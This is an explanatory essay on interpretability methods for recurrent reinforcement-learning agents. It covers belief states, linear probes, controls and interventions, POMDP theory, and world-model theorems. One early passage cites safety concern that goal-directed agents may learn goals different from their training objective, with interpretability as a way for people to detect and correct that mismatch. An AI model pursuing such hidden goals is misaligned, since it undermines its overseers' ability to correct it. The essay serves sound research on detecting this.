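# Probing recurrent reinforcement learning agents for belief states and planning

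## Recurrent agents, and the tools for reading their memory

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The method has produced programs that play board games and video games, and language models that reason at length before they answer.

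Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns one point for each patch of dirt it picks up and loses a hundredth of a point for every second it runs. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has sensed into a next move, usually by giving a probability for each possible move. The value of a situation is the total reward the robot can expect from then on if it follows its policy, so a dirty room has a higher value than a clean one. Many agents compute both a policy and a value estimate, and training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the estimate.

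Suppose the robot is in a flat with two bedrooms whose doorways look exactly alike, and it has already cleaned one of them. Its camera shows the same picture at either door, but it should enter only the bedroom it hasn't cleaned. This environment is partially observable, because the observation leaves out part of the true state that matters for the decision. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A robot that acts only on the current picture has to treat both doors the same way. To do better, it must retain information from earlier. In theory, the ideal information to retain is a belief state, which is the probability distribution over the true states of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done. At the door, that might be a 70 per cent chance that this is the clean bedroom and a 30 per cent chance that it is the other one.

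### What a recurrent network carries from step to step

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying with stored weights, adding up and applying a simple nonlinear function, several times over. The numbers in between are its activations. A feedforward network starts afresh with every input. A recurrent network feeds some of its own activations back in at the next step:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

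In this formula, x_t is the observation at step t, f is the network and h_t is the hidden state, the activations that pass from one step to the next. The agent computes its policy and value estimate from h_t. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design, the hidden state includes the cell state, a store with learned gates that control what enters, what stays and what the rest of the network can read. The weights of f are fixed after training and only the hidden state changes as the agent acts, so any memory of the current episode must be in the hidden state.

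Training adjusts the network's weights using reward, without specifying what the hidden state should store. The hidden state is a few hundred or a few thousand unlabelled numbers.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sorts planning agents by how much of the planning process their designers built by hand. AlphaZero, a board-game program, has the rules of the game and a handwritten procedure for trying out moves ahead. MuZero learns its own model of the environment and searches it with a handwritten procedure. Thinker also learns how to search, though it still uses a separate model. A model-free agent has none of these parts. Its designers neither give it a model of the environment nor explicitly train it to build one; it only learns to choose actions or predict reward.

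"Model-free" therefore describes only how people built and trained the agent. Training may still produce something that works like a model if it helps the agent earn more reward. So we can ask whether the hidden state holds a belief (an estimate of the parts of the world the agent cannot currently see) and whether it holds a plan (a sequence of moves the agent has yet to make).

An agent's memory can hold a belief state without a plan, or the reverse. A robot might accurately track which rooms it has cleaned and still always drive to the nearest dirt. Another might store a route through the flat but have no estimate of what it cannot see. Which question is worth asking also depends on the task. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the whole board is visible, so there is no hidden state to form beliefs about, and if memory helps, it must help in some other way.

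Safety researchers care mostly about plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning may have learned goals that differ from the training objective. Knowing how a network represents a plan and an objective could help people detect or correct the mismatch.

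### Plans, search and planning

Much of the disagreement about these agents is over what counts as planning. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the network represents before the agent carries it out. The definition requires a representation because any agent with fixed habits in a predictable world will follow a predictable sequence of actions, even if it doesn't plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues turn this into a test with two parts. First, a simple readout should be able to predict what the agent will do in a situation it might reach later, given that situation and the network's current state. Second, an edit to the network's state that changes the readout's prediction should change the later action to match. Because the readout takes the future situation as an input, the plan can be closer to a set of signposts, each showing which way to go from a given spot, than to a list of moves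 such as "left, left, up".

Search also requires an agent to generate several candidate plans, evaluate their outcomes and choose among them. The plans may be partial and the evaluation may be rough.

Bush and colleagues use a standard that lies between having a plan and searching. They say an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
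3. The plans guide it when it acts.

They compare this with older definitions. Classical AI treats planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel define it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement learning usually adds that the agent must consult a model of the world. The three conditions drop this requirement, though the agent must still predict consequences by some means. All of this concerns planning at the moment of decision. The three conditions do not cover background planning, in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy.

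An agent could form a plan, evaluate it and follow it without searching. For example, it might draft one route, detect that the route runs into a wall, and repair it, without ever holding two plans side by side. This distinction matters in practice because Taufeeque and colleagues found good evidence of a plan in their network but little evidence of search, while Bush and colleagues describe a closely related network as doing something like search. The two accounts differ partly because the networks differ and partly because of how the terms are used.

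Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to test, because a network that improves its plan from one moment to the next might be predicting consequences, or it might be applying a rule of thumb that happens to remove bad routes. Researchers can test the other two by looking for a stored plan, and by altering it to see whether the agent follows the new version.

### Linear probes

Looking for a stored plan, or a stored belief, usually begins with a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method as it grew up in language research, where the idea is to train a small classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe is the simplest version. To find out whether the vacuum robot's hidden state records which bedroom is clean, a researcher would go through these steps:

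1. Run the finished agent for many episodes, and save the hidden state at every step.
2. Label each saved state with the true answer, "left bedroom clean" or "right bedroom clean", which the researcher can look up in the simulator.
3. Give each answer k a list of weights w_k, as long as the hidden state. The score for that answer is the sum of each activation times its weight, w_k · h. Training adjusts these weights, and leaves the agent's own weights alone, until the right answer tends to get the highest score.
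4. Test the probe on episodes it has not seen.

If the variable is something the agent will do later, researchers can label a step only once they know what the agent did. Bush and colleagues therefore had to wait until the episode ended and label each step from the record.

Accuracy can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If the robot will never again touch nine floor tiles out of ten, a probe that always answers "never" is right 90 per cent of the time without using any information from the robot's memory. Bush and colleagues faced this imbalance and reported macro F1, which scores each answer separately and then averages the scores, so a probe can't score well just by getting the common answer right.

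Researchers keep the probe linear so that it can add up evidence already present in the network but do little computing of its own. A failed probe therefore proves little, because the network may store the variable in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, for example, a probe could predict fairly well which way the agent would move onto a given square, but it was poor at predicting which move the agent would make a given number of steps later.

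### How a probe can mislead

A successful probe also needs further checks, because a probe can score highly in at least three ways on a network that makes no interesting use of the variable.

The probe may have learned the task by itself, since a classifier with enough weights and data can memorise which activations go with which answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The language model cannot have learned these tags, because they were made up for the experiment, so any success on the control task must come from what the probe learned in its own training.

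A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual remedy for probes that are too large, did not reliably increase selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did, and it barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

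Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls, but object that giving each word a fixed random tag does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task its tag never changes, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. The objection has less force when the aim is only to measure how much a probe can memorise. For the robot, an equivalent control would assign each floor tile a fixed random label. A probe that learns those labels well has enough capacity to memorise a floor plan.

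A probe can also succeed because the input already contains the answer. If the robot's camera image includes a lit sign reading "clean", a probe on the hidden state will decode that the room is clean, but so would a probe on the image. Training the same kind of probe on the raw observation and comparing the results, as Bush and colleagues did, checks for this. The current observation alone is too weak a baseline for a variable that depends on the past. A belief is a function of the whole history, so a fair comparison also gives the baseline probe earlier observations.

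Comparison with a linear probe on the raw input can still overstate what a network has learned. That probe sees only weighted sums of the input, while even a network with random weights combines its inputs nonlinearly, which may make new information readable by a linear probe. A recurrent network with random weights also retains a fading trace of recent inputs. A further check is therefore to probe an untrained network of the same design. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this with a network that builds candidate drug molecules step by step, probing the trained network and a copy with random weights for chemical properties of 32,054 molecules. For every property, the two scores were within 0.036 of each other. On drug-likeness, the main property, the untrained copy scored 0.581 and the trained network 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training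 had clearly achieved something that the probes did not detect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The result came from running many comparisons without correcting for their number. Shuffling the labels so that they no longer match the activations catches errors of that sort. It is harder to catch results that are well above chance but only slightly better than an untrained network's, which is why probes should also be tested on untrained copies of the network. This test takes little compute. Twenty copies are enough, in principle, to get a p-value just below 0.05, because the smallest p-value the test can give is one divided by the number of copies plus one. An untrained agent wanders aimlessly,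 so for a like-for-like comparison the untrained network should receive the observations that the trained agent collected.

The remaining case is that the network holds the information but does not use it. The brightness of the room may stay in the robot's hidden state because the camera picks it up and nothing erases it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when their task does not need them. If the untrained copy holds the variable just as clearly, then training did not put it there. But the trained network could still use information that was present without training, or ignore information that training added. No probe, however well controlled, can show whether the network uses the variable. To test that, one has to change the variable inside the network and watch what the agent does.

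### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose a probe has found the direction in the robot's hidden state that represents "left bedroom clean". The robot is at the left door, that bedroom is still dirty, and the probe reads "dirty". The researcher predicts that, if the robot uses this information, making the state read "clean" will send it past the door. The researcher then changes the activations and lets the network continue. For comparison, the researcher also makes the same edit along a random direction, because any disturbance can make an agent take a different route. In several of the tests by Bush and colleagues, random vectors of similar length produced the desired route in about three cases out of ten.

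There are several ways to make the change. Bush and colleagues add the probe's weight list for the desired answer to the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues look for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

The letter p stands for the probe's weights and ‖p‖² for the sum of their squares. For example, if the hidden state is h = (1, 0) and the probe is p = (1, 1), the score is 1. To raise it to 3, the formula adds 2 × (0.5, 0.5), which gives h′ = (2, 1). If the score had already been 3 or more, the formula would have changed nothing. In a third method, called activation patching, the researcher runs the agent in two situations and copies all or part of the hidden state from one run into the other.

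When such an edit fails, the reason is often unclear. The network may not use the variable, or it may keep a second copy elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that redundant pathways can hide the effect of removing one of them. The edited part may also conflict with the rest of the hidden state.

### How an intervention can mislead

The first problem with a successful edit is that it may push activations outside their normal range, where the network's behaviour is little evidence of how it usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a disc to show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural states are pairs of numbers that never lie further than 1 from the centre. Combining the first number from the state (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from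 the centre and is a state the network has never been in.

Whether an unnatural state does harm depends on how the network responds to it. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network that sorts states into A and B. One of its units adds the first two inputs, subtracts the other two, and fires only if the total is above zero. The total is zero or less for every natural state, so the unit never fires. Adding the average difference between the two groups, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) moves it towards A and gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's total is now 0.5, so it fires, and the network classifies the state as A. The experiment looks like a success, but the result depends on a unit that no natural A state activates.

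An edit can also seem to do nothing in the situations tested but change behaviour in others. Some departures from the network's normal activations are harmless, such as a change along a direction that has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their edits stray and test them in a range of contexts. In agents, the effects of excessive edits are often easy to see. Taufeeque and colleagues note that strong edits can make their agent act at random.

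The other problem is harder to notice, because the edit can look modest and the behaviour can match the prediction exactly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network turns one number x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). It then adds twice the second number to the third, so its output always equals x. x reaches the output through the third number. The first number has no connection to the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

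When the input is 3, the network's hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3), and when it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Copying from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the hidden numbers to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the input had been 5. A researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, even though the third number, which actually carries it, is still 3. The difference along this direction came from the disconnected first number, and the edit transferred part of it to the dormant second number.

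To check for this, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeat the edit with what is left. In the toy network, that leaves the second number, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. They found a real instance in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Copying along one trained direction inside a layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. With the disconnected part removed, the cut was 13.5 per cent, and copying the entire layer did not reduce the preference at all. Researchers still dispute how to interpret cases like this. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the labels in the toy network depend partly on the choice of axes, because a suitable rotation of the three axes puts the "illusory" direction in the place of the faithful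 one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since developed the comparison with the entire layer into a method. They propose copying the whole state as the reference for any partial edit, because this involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the other parts must be in the opposite direction.

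This happens easily in the toy network. Copying from the run on 5 into the run on 3 along the direction that mixes all three numbers equally gives an output of 7, although copying the whole state gives 5. A method that trains its direction to have the largest possible effect will move towards directions like that one. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that, on a benchmark of language tasks, the leading method of this kind scored a median of two to three times what the whole-state copy did, and that most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective. Directions from a linear probe are less prone to this problem, because the probe learns from the states and its training doesn't reward the effect of an edit. But the problem can still arise through the strength of the edit, which researchers often tune to make the effect as large as possible.

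### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A theorem can show that any agent that performs well enough must carry certain information. It applies to a particular network only to the extent that the network meets its assumptions, and it does not show where the information is or what form it takes.

Behaviour is the weakest evidence among observations of actual networks. An agent may play better with more time to compute because it is planning, or because it has good habits that need a few extra steps to settle. Behavioural tests are still worth doing first because they are easy to run, need no access to the network's internals, and show whether there is anything to explain.

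Decoding comes next. With control labels, a raw-input baseline and an untrained copy of the agent for comparison, a probe can show that the hidden state contains a variable in readable form and that training contributed to this. Applying a probe at successive moments can also show a plan forming, which is evidence about the first of the three conditions for planning. Only an intervention can show that the plan guides the agent, and only if the edited state stays close to natural ones and comparison edits don't have the same effect.

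The strongest evidence comes from tracing how the network's weights compute the variable and turn it into an action. This work is slow and usually covers only part of a network. It is also the best hope of testing the condition about evaluation, because a mechanism that compares outcomes should be visible in the weights. An account of the weights can still be wrong, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy networks in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour. An account is most trustworthy when it correctly predicts a failure, or the result of an edit, that researchers did not use to develop it.

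## What theory says an agent must remember

Some of what an agent has to remember follows from the task alone, before anyone looks inside a network. The starting point is an exact definition of a POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give it six parts:

- a finite set of true states s
- a set of actions a
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
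- a reward function R(s, a)
- a set of observations o
- an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

The agent sees the observations and never the states. Its belief b gives each state s a probability b(s), and Bayes' rule says how to revise the belief after each step:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the next state by moving the old probabilities to wherever the action might have led. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely and less to the rest. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

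Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares running west to east, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square, moves east and doesn't see the goal. Its belief should now assign the four squares probabilities of (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The agent is now fairly sure it is at the east end, even though every square it has seen looked the same.

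### Why the belief is enough

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief. The expected reward of an action is Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), so it is the same after both. The probability of each next observation is also the same, because it depends only on the belief and the action. Each observation then updates the belief in the same way in both cases, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Every way of continuing therefore earns the same expected reward after either history, and an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. The belief is thus a sufficient statistic for acting optimally.

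The result goes back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965), which turns a partially observable problem into a fully observable one whose states are beliefs. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) showed that, with a limited number of steps left, the best achievable reward is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. This is because the value of a fixed plan for responding to each possible observation is the average of its values in the true states, weighted by their probabilities b(s). With two states, the plan's value plotted against the belief is a straight line, and the best achievable reward at each belief is the height of the highest line there.

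This theory doesn't explain how a model-free agent could get a belief, since the update requires T and O, which the agent isn't given. Even with a model, exact planning over beliefs usually takes too much computation. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, note that recurrent agents can do well without a model, though their hidden states are hard to interpret as beliefs. One reason for this difficulty appears in a problem with only two states.

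### The tiger problem

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward. The agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can lose 1 point to listen, and hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side with probability 0.15. The tiger stays put until the agent opens a door, and then the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

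Before listening, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so it is better to pay for another growl. If that also comes from the left, the belief becomes

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 points. If the second growl comes from the right, the belief goes back to 0.5. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side has growled twice more than the other. The most likely location of the tiger would not be enough to remember, because it is the same at 0.85 and at 0.97, where the agent should do different things.

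The policy also shows that the agent doesn't need to store a probability. Let d be the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right. Each left growl multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, and each right growl divides them by the same amount. Only the difference survives:

b / (1 − b) = (0.85 / 0.15)^d, so b = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.73d))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens near 0 and 1. Since d and b determine each other, either one is a sufficient statistic.

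| Growl difference d | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.970 |
| Probability that the next growl comes from the left | 0.171 | 0.255 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 0.829 |

Kaelbling and colleagues turn the optimal policy into a plan graph, a small machine that moves from node to node as the agent hears growls. It needs one node for each column of the table and never calculates a probability. If growls are 0.65 reliable instead of 0.85, it needs more nodes, because the agent has to hear five more growls from one side than the other before it opens a door.

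Suppose that a trained agent's hidden state contains d, and a researcher fits a linear probe to predict the belief. If the five values of d are equally common, the best straight line explains 97 per cent of the variance, though it predicts a probability of 1.02 at d = 2. If the agent had to keep listening, so that d ranged evenly from −10 to 10, most beliefs would be close to 0 or 1 and the best line would explain only 83 per cent. The researcher might conclude that the agent tracks the belief imperfectly, even though the belief can be computed exactly from d.

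The fix in this case is to probe for the log odds, log(b / (1 − b)), which equal 1.73d. Training a linear classifier with a logistic output to predict which side the tiger is on also works, because it will learn the weight 1.73 and its output will be the belief. Log odds suit the tiger problem because the tiger doesn't move, so each growl adds or subtracts a fixed amount. They aren't always the better target. When the true state changes, the prediction step of the update averages probabilities, which is linear in the belief but not in its logarithm, so researchers have good reason to try both. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network stores probabilities, since here a probe can read a perfect belief from a simple counter.

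### When less than the belief will do

The belief covers every part of the true state, including parts that do not affect reward. A robot vacuum cleaner's belief may include the probability that a light is on in the next room, but the robot can drop this information if the light affects neither its rewards nor anything it will need to predict. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that trained networks tend to drop such variables.

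Even uncertainty about things that matter can be harmless. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that not knowing the true state costs nothing exactly when some single action is best in every state that is still possible. For a choice between two actions, they give the cost of not knowing as

½ (E|δ| − |E δ|)

where δ is the difference in cost between the actions in a given state and E is the average over the belief. If the agent in the tiger problem had to open a door after one growl, δ would be 110 in one state and −110 in the other. The formula gives ½ (110 − 77) = 16.5 points, which is the gap between the 10 points it would earn if it knew where the tiger was and the −6.5 it can expect. If both states favoured the same door, the two terms would cancel.

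Meng and colleagues also work out how little information a decision can require. Their agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to an uncertain end point on a plane, and its loss is the squared distance from that point to a goal. Three numbers are enough to make the best choice for every possible goal, however many true states there are. Two are the coordinates of the difference between the two actions' average end points, and the third is the difference between their average squared distances from the origin. These numbers are enough for one decision, but a recurrent agent also has to update its memory, and two histories that give the same three numbers now may give different ones after the next observation.

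Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced predictive state representations in 2001. These handle updating by describing the state entirely through predictions about observations. In the version used in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), a test is a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. The predictive state is the list of success probabilities for a chosen set of tests. If the set is rich enough, the list is sufficient for making decisions. To update each probability after action a and observation o, the agent divides the probability of seeing o and then passing the test by the probability of seeing o.

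In the tiger problem, one test is enough. The agent listens, and the test succeeds if it hears a growl from the left. The probability of success is 0.15 + 0.7b, the bottom row of the table, so an agent could store 0.745 where a Bayesian would store 0.85, and a linear probe can convert one into the other. More generally, the success probability of any test is a weighted sum of the b(s), so if a linear probe can recover the full belief, a linear probe can also recover every such prediction. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because when no test can distinguish two true states, the predictive state contains only their combined probability.

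A memory can also be slightly wrong and still useful. The approximate information state (Subramanian and colleagues, 2019 and 2022) is a summary that predicts the next reward and its own next value to within small errors, and those errors limit how much reward the agent loses. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025) object that the 2019 work gave no systematic way to construct such a summary. They analyse a simple candidate, the last l actions and observations. They prove that its error falls exponentially as l grows, provided that every update brings any two beliefs closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so that old evidence matters less over time.

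The tiger problem doesn't meet the condition. A growl from the left moves beliefs of 0.1 and 0.2 to about 0.39 and 0.59, which doubles the gap. If an agent remembers only the last ten growls, and they alternated between left and right, ending on the right, it can't tell whether d is 0 (there were no earlier growls) or −1 (there was one earlier growl, from the right). After one more growl from the right, it should keep listening in the first case and open the left-hand door in the second. But ten alternating growls have a probability below one in ten thousand, so the mistake lowers the average reward very little, and an agent can perform well with a memory that is not quite sufficient.

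### Memory trained over many tasks

Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that training should produce a memory of this kind if a network with memory trains on many related tasks.

Suppose a recurrent network receives sequences of coin flips, each from a new coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It predicts the probability that the next flip is heads, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Among all the sequences that begin with three heads and a tail, the next flip is heads two thirds of the time. The output that minimises the average penalty is therefore 2/3, which is also what Bayes' rule gives with a uniform prior over biases. Although the network is never given a prior or a coin's bias, the mix of coins acts as the prior, and minimising the average penalty has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule.

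The same argument applies to actions as well as predictions. If an agent's reward is averaged over many tasks and it doesn't know which one it is in, the policy with the highest average reward is Bayes-optimal. That policy explores to identify the task whenever doing so raises the average reward. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that this setting is a special kind of POMDP. The task's identity is a part of the true state that stays fixed for the whole episode, and the belief is a distribution over tasks.

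This argument describes the best possible network, and actual training may stop well short of it. It also applies only to the tasks in the training mix. A network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases will be too slow to recognise a fair coin if nearly all the coins in later tasks are fair. Finally, the argument specifies the network's outputs but not what the network stores in memory to produce them. For the coin, the memory could hold the two counts, the proportion of heads with the number of flips, or some scrambled version of either.

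### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can extract a world model from the behaviour of an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They define a world model as an estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which is different from a belief about the current state.

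They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem then bounds the error of the extracted model:

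|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. With n = 10,001, even the second agent's error is at most 0.01.

The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability and then swings shut. It can meet its goal in two ways: turn left now and then have the door open on at most k of 100 pushes, or turn right now and then have it open on more than k. A capable robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches at a value of k close to 100 times the door's probability of opening.

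The theorem requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, even an optimal policy reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. However, the requirement to be competent at every goal seems stricter than necessary. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

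Full observability is a more serious restriction for recurrent agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it and also allows random policies, as long as δ is below one half. This works because the goals still refer to true states. In the proof, the agent places its bet with its first action and then moves at random, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need the transition probabilities. It clearly wouldn't need them in a world where every state looks the same. Agents usually train on rewards they can influence without identifying the true state, so we can infer little from this version of the theorem about what such training requires.

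Nayebi instead asks which histories an agent's memory must distinguish. He observes that the classical results show that a belief is sufficient for optimal action, but not that it is necessary. His agents bet on tests of the kind used in predictive state representations, and he proves that an agent must lose reward if its memory merges two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. In the tiger problem, histories with d = 2 and d = −2 are such a pair. An agent that can tell them apart wins 83 per cent of its bets on the next growl, while one that can't must bet the same way in both cases and so wins 50 per cent across the two.

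This result holds under partial observability and requires only that the agent perform well on average. It covers only distinctions that the agent's tasks test, and it guarantees less than a full belief. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test, so simple bets cannot be used to determine how confident an agent should be. Determining this requires the agent to also choose between the test and lotteries with known odds.

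### What the network inside is free to do

A transition model describes the environment, which doesn't change during an episode, so a network can keep it entirely in its weights. A belief changes with every observation, so a recurrent agent can keep it only in the hidden state, and Nayebi's result applies directly to that state. If a trained agent bets well, its hidden state must differ between histories that require opposite bets.

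How it differs depends on the network. Nayebi proves that, as their losses approach zero, two agents' memories must match up to an invertible recoding, but only if neither memory keeps distinctions that the tests don't require. It isn't obvious why real networks would meet this condition. Even when they do, the recoding may be nonlinear, as it is between the growl difference and the belief. So no theorem guarantees that a linear probe will find the information in an agent's memory.

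The theorems also don't show that the agent uses a model to think ahead, as Richens and colleagues say of their own. Researchers often use interventions to settle that question, but Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning risks being circular. They argue that expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its representation of the world already assumes that it has a causal world model. The objection is fair if researchers take the sensible response for granted, but an experiment does test the assumption if the agent could have ignored the edit or behaved erratically.

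The theory doesn't require an agent to remember plans. In the tiger problem, an agent can act optimally by following a plan graph and looking up one action per node, because the possible futures were compared before it started. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, so the current observation is already a sufficient statistic. The world-model theorem doesn't apply there, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so the agent can't get from every state to every other. Memory can help a Sokoban agent only by saving the results of earlier computation.

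## Decoding beliefs where the exact answer is known

In a small enough task, researchers can apply Bayes' rule to the agent's past observations and actions to calculate exactly what it should believe at each step. They can then compare the network's hidden state with that belief. Trained networks do well in these comparisons, but so do some networks with random weights, which makes it hard to tell what training contributed.

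### How much information the hidden state carries

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning. For each possible action, the network estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. They compared five recurrent designs, including the LSTM and a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU).

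The simplest task is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor 50 steps long, and its first observation shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. After that, every square looks the same until the junction, where the agent has to turn the right way to earn 4 points.

To measure how closely the hidden state h and the belief b are related, Lambrechts and colleagues used mutual information:

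I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [ p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)) ]

The sum covers every pair of hidden state and belief that can occur together at a randomly chosen step, and becomes an integral if they are continuous. If the two were independent, p(h, b) would equal p(h) p(b), so every logarithm would be zero. The sum also equals H(b) − H(b | h), where H(b) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b) is the uncertainty about the belief before looking at the hidden state, and H(b | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

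Mutual information stays the same under any invertible recoding. In the tiger problem, a memory that stores the growl difference therefore has the same mutual information with the belief as a memory that stores the belief itself. The curved relationship between the two distorts a linear probe's results but does not affect mutual information.

Mutual information can't exceed H(b), and in the T-maze H(b) is easy to calculate. The agent can be in any of 51 squares before the episode ends, and the treasure can be in two places, which gives 102 true states. The agent's moves never fail, so an ideal observer always knows which state it is in, and each belief puts all its probability on one state. An agent that walks straight to the junction spends one step in each square, so the 102 beliefs are equally common:

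H(b) = −102 × (1/102) × log₂(1/102) = log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits

The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of 100 steps, the maximum is log₂ 202 ≈ 7.66 bits, and the best networks reached about 7.0 bits.

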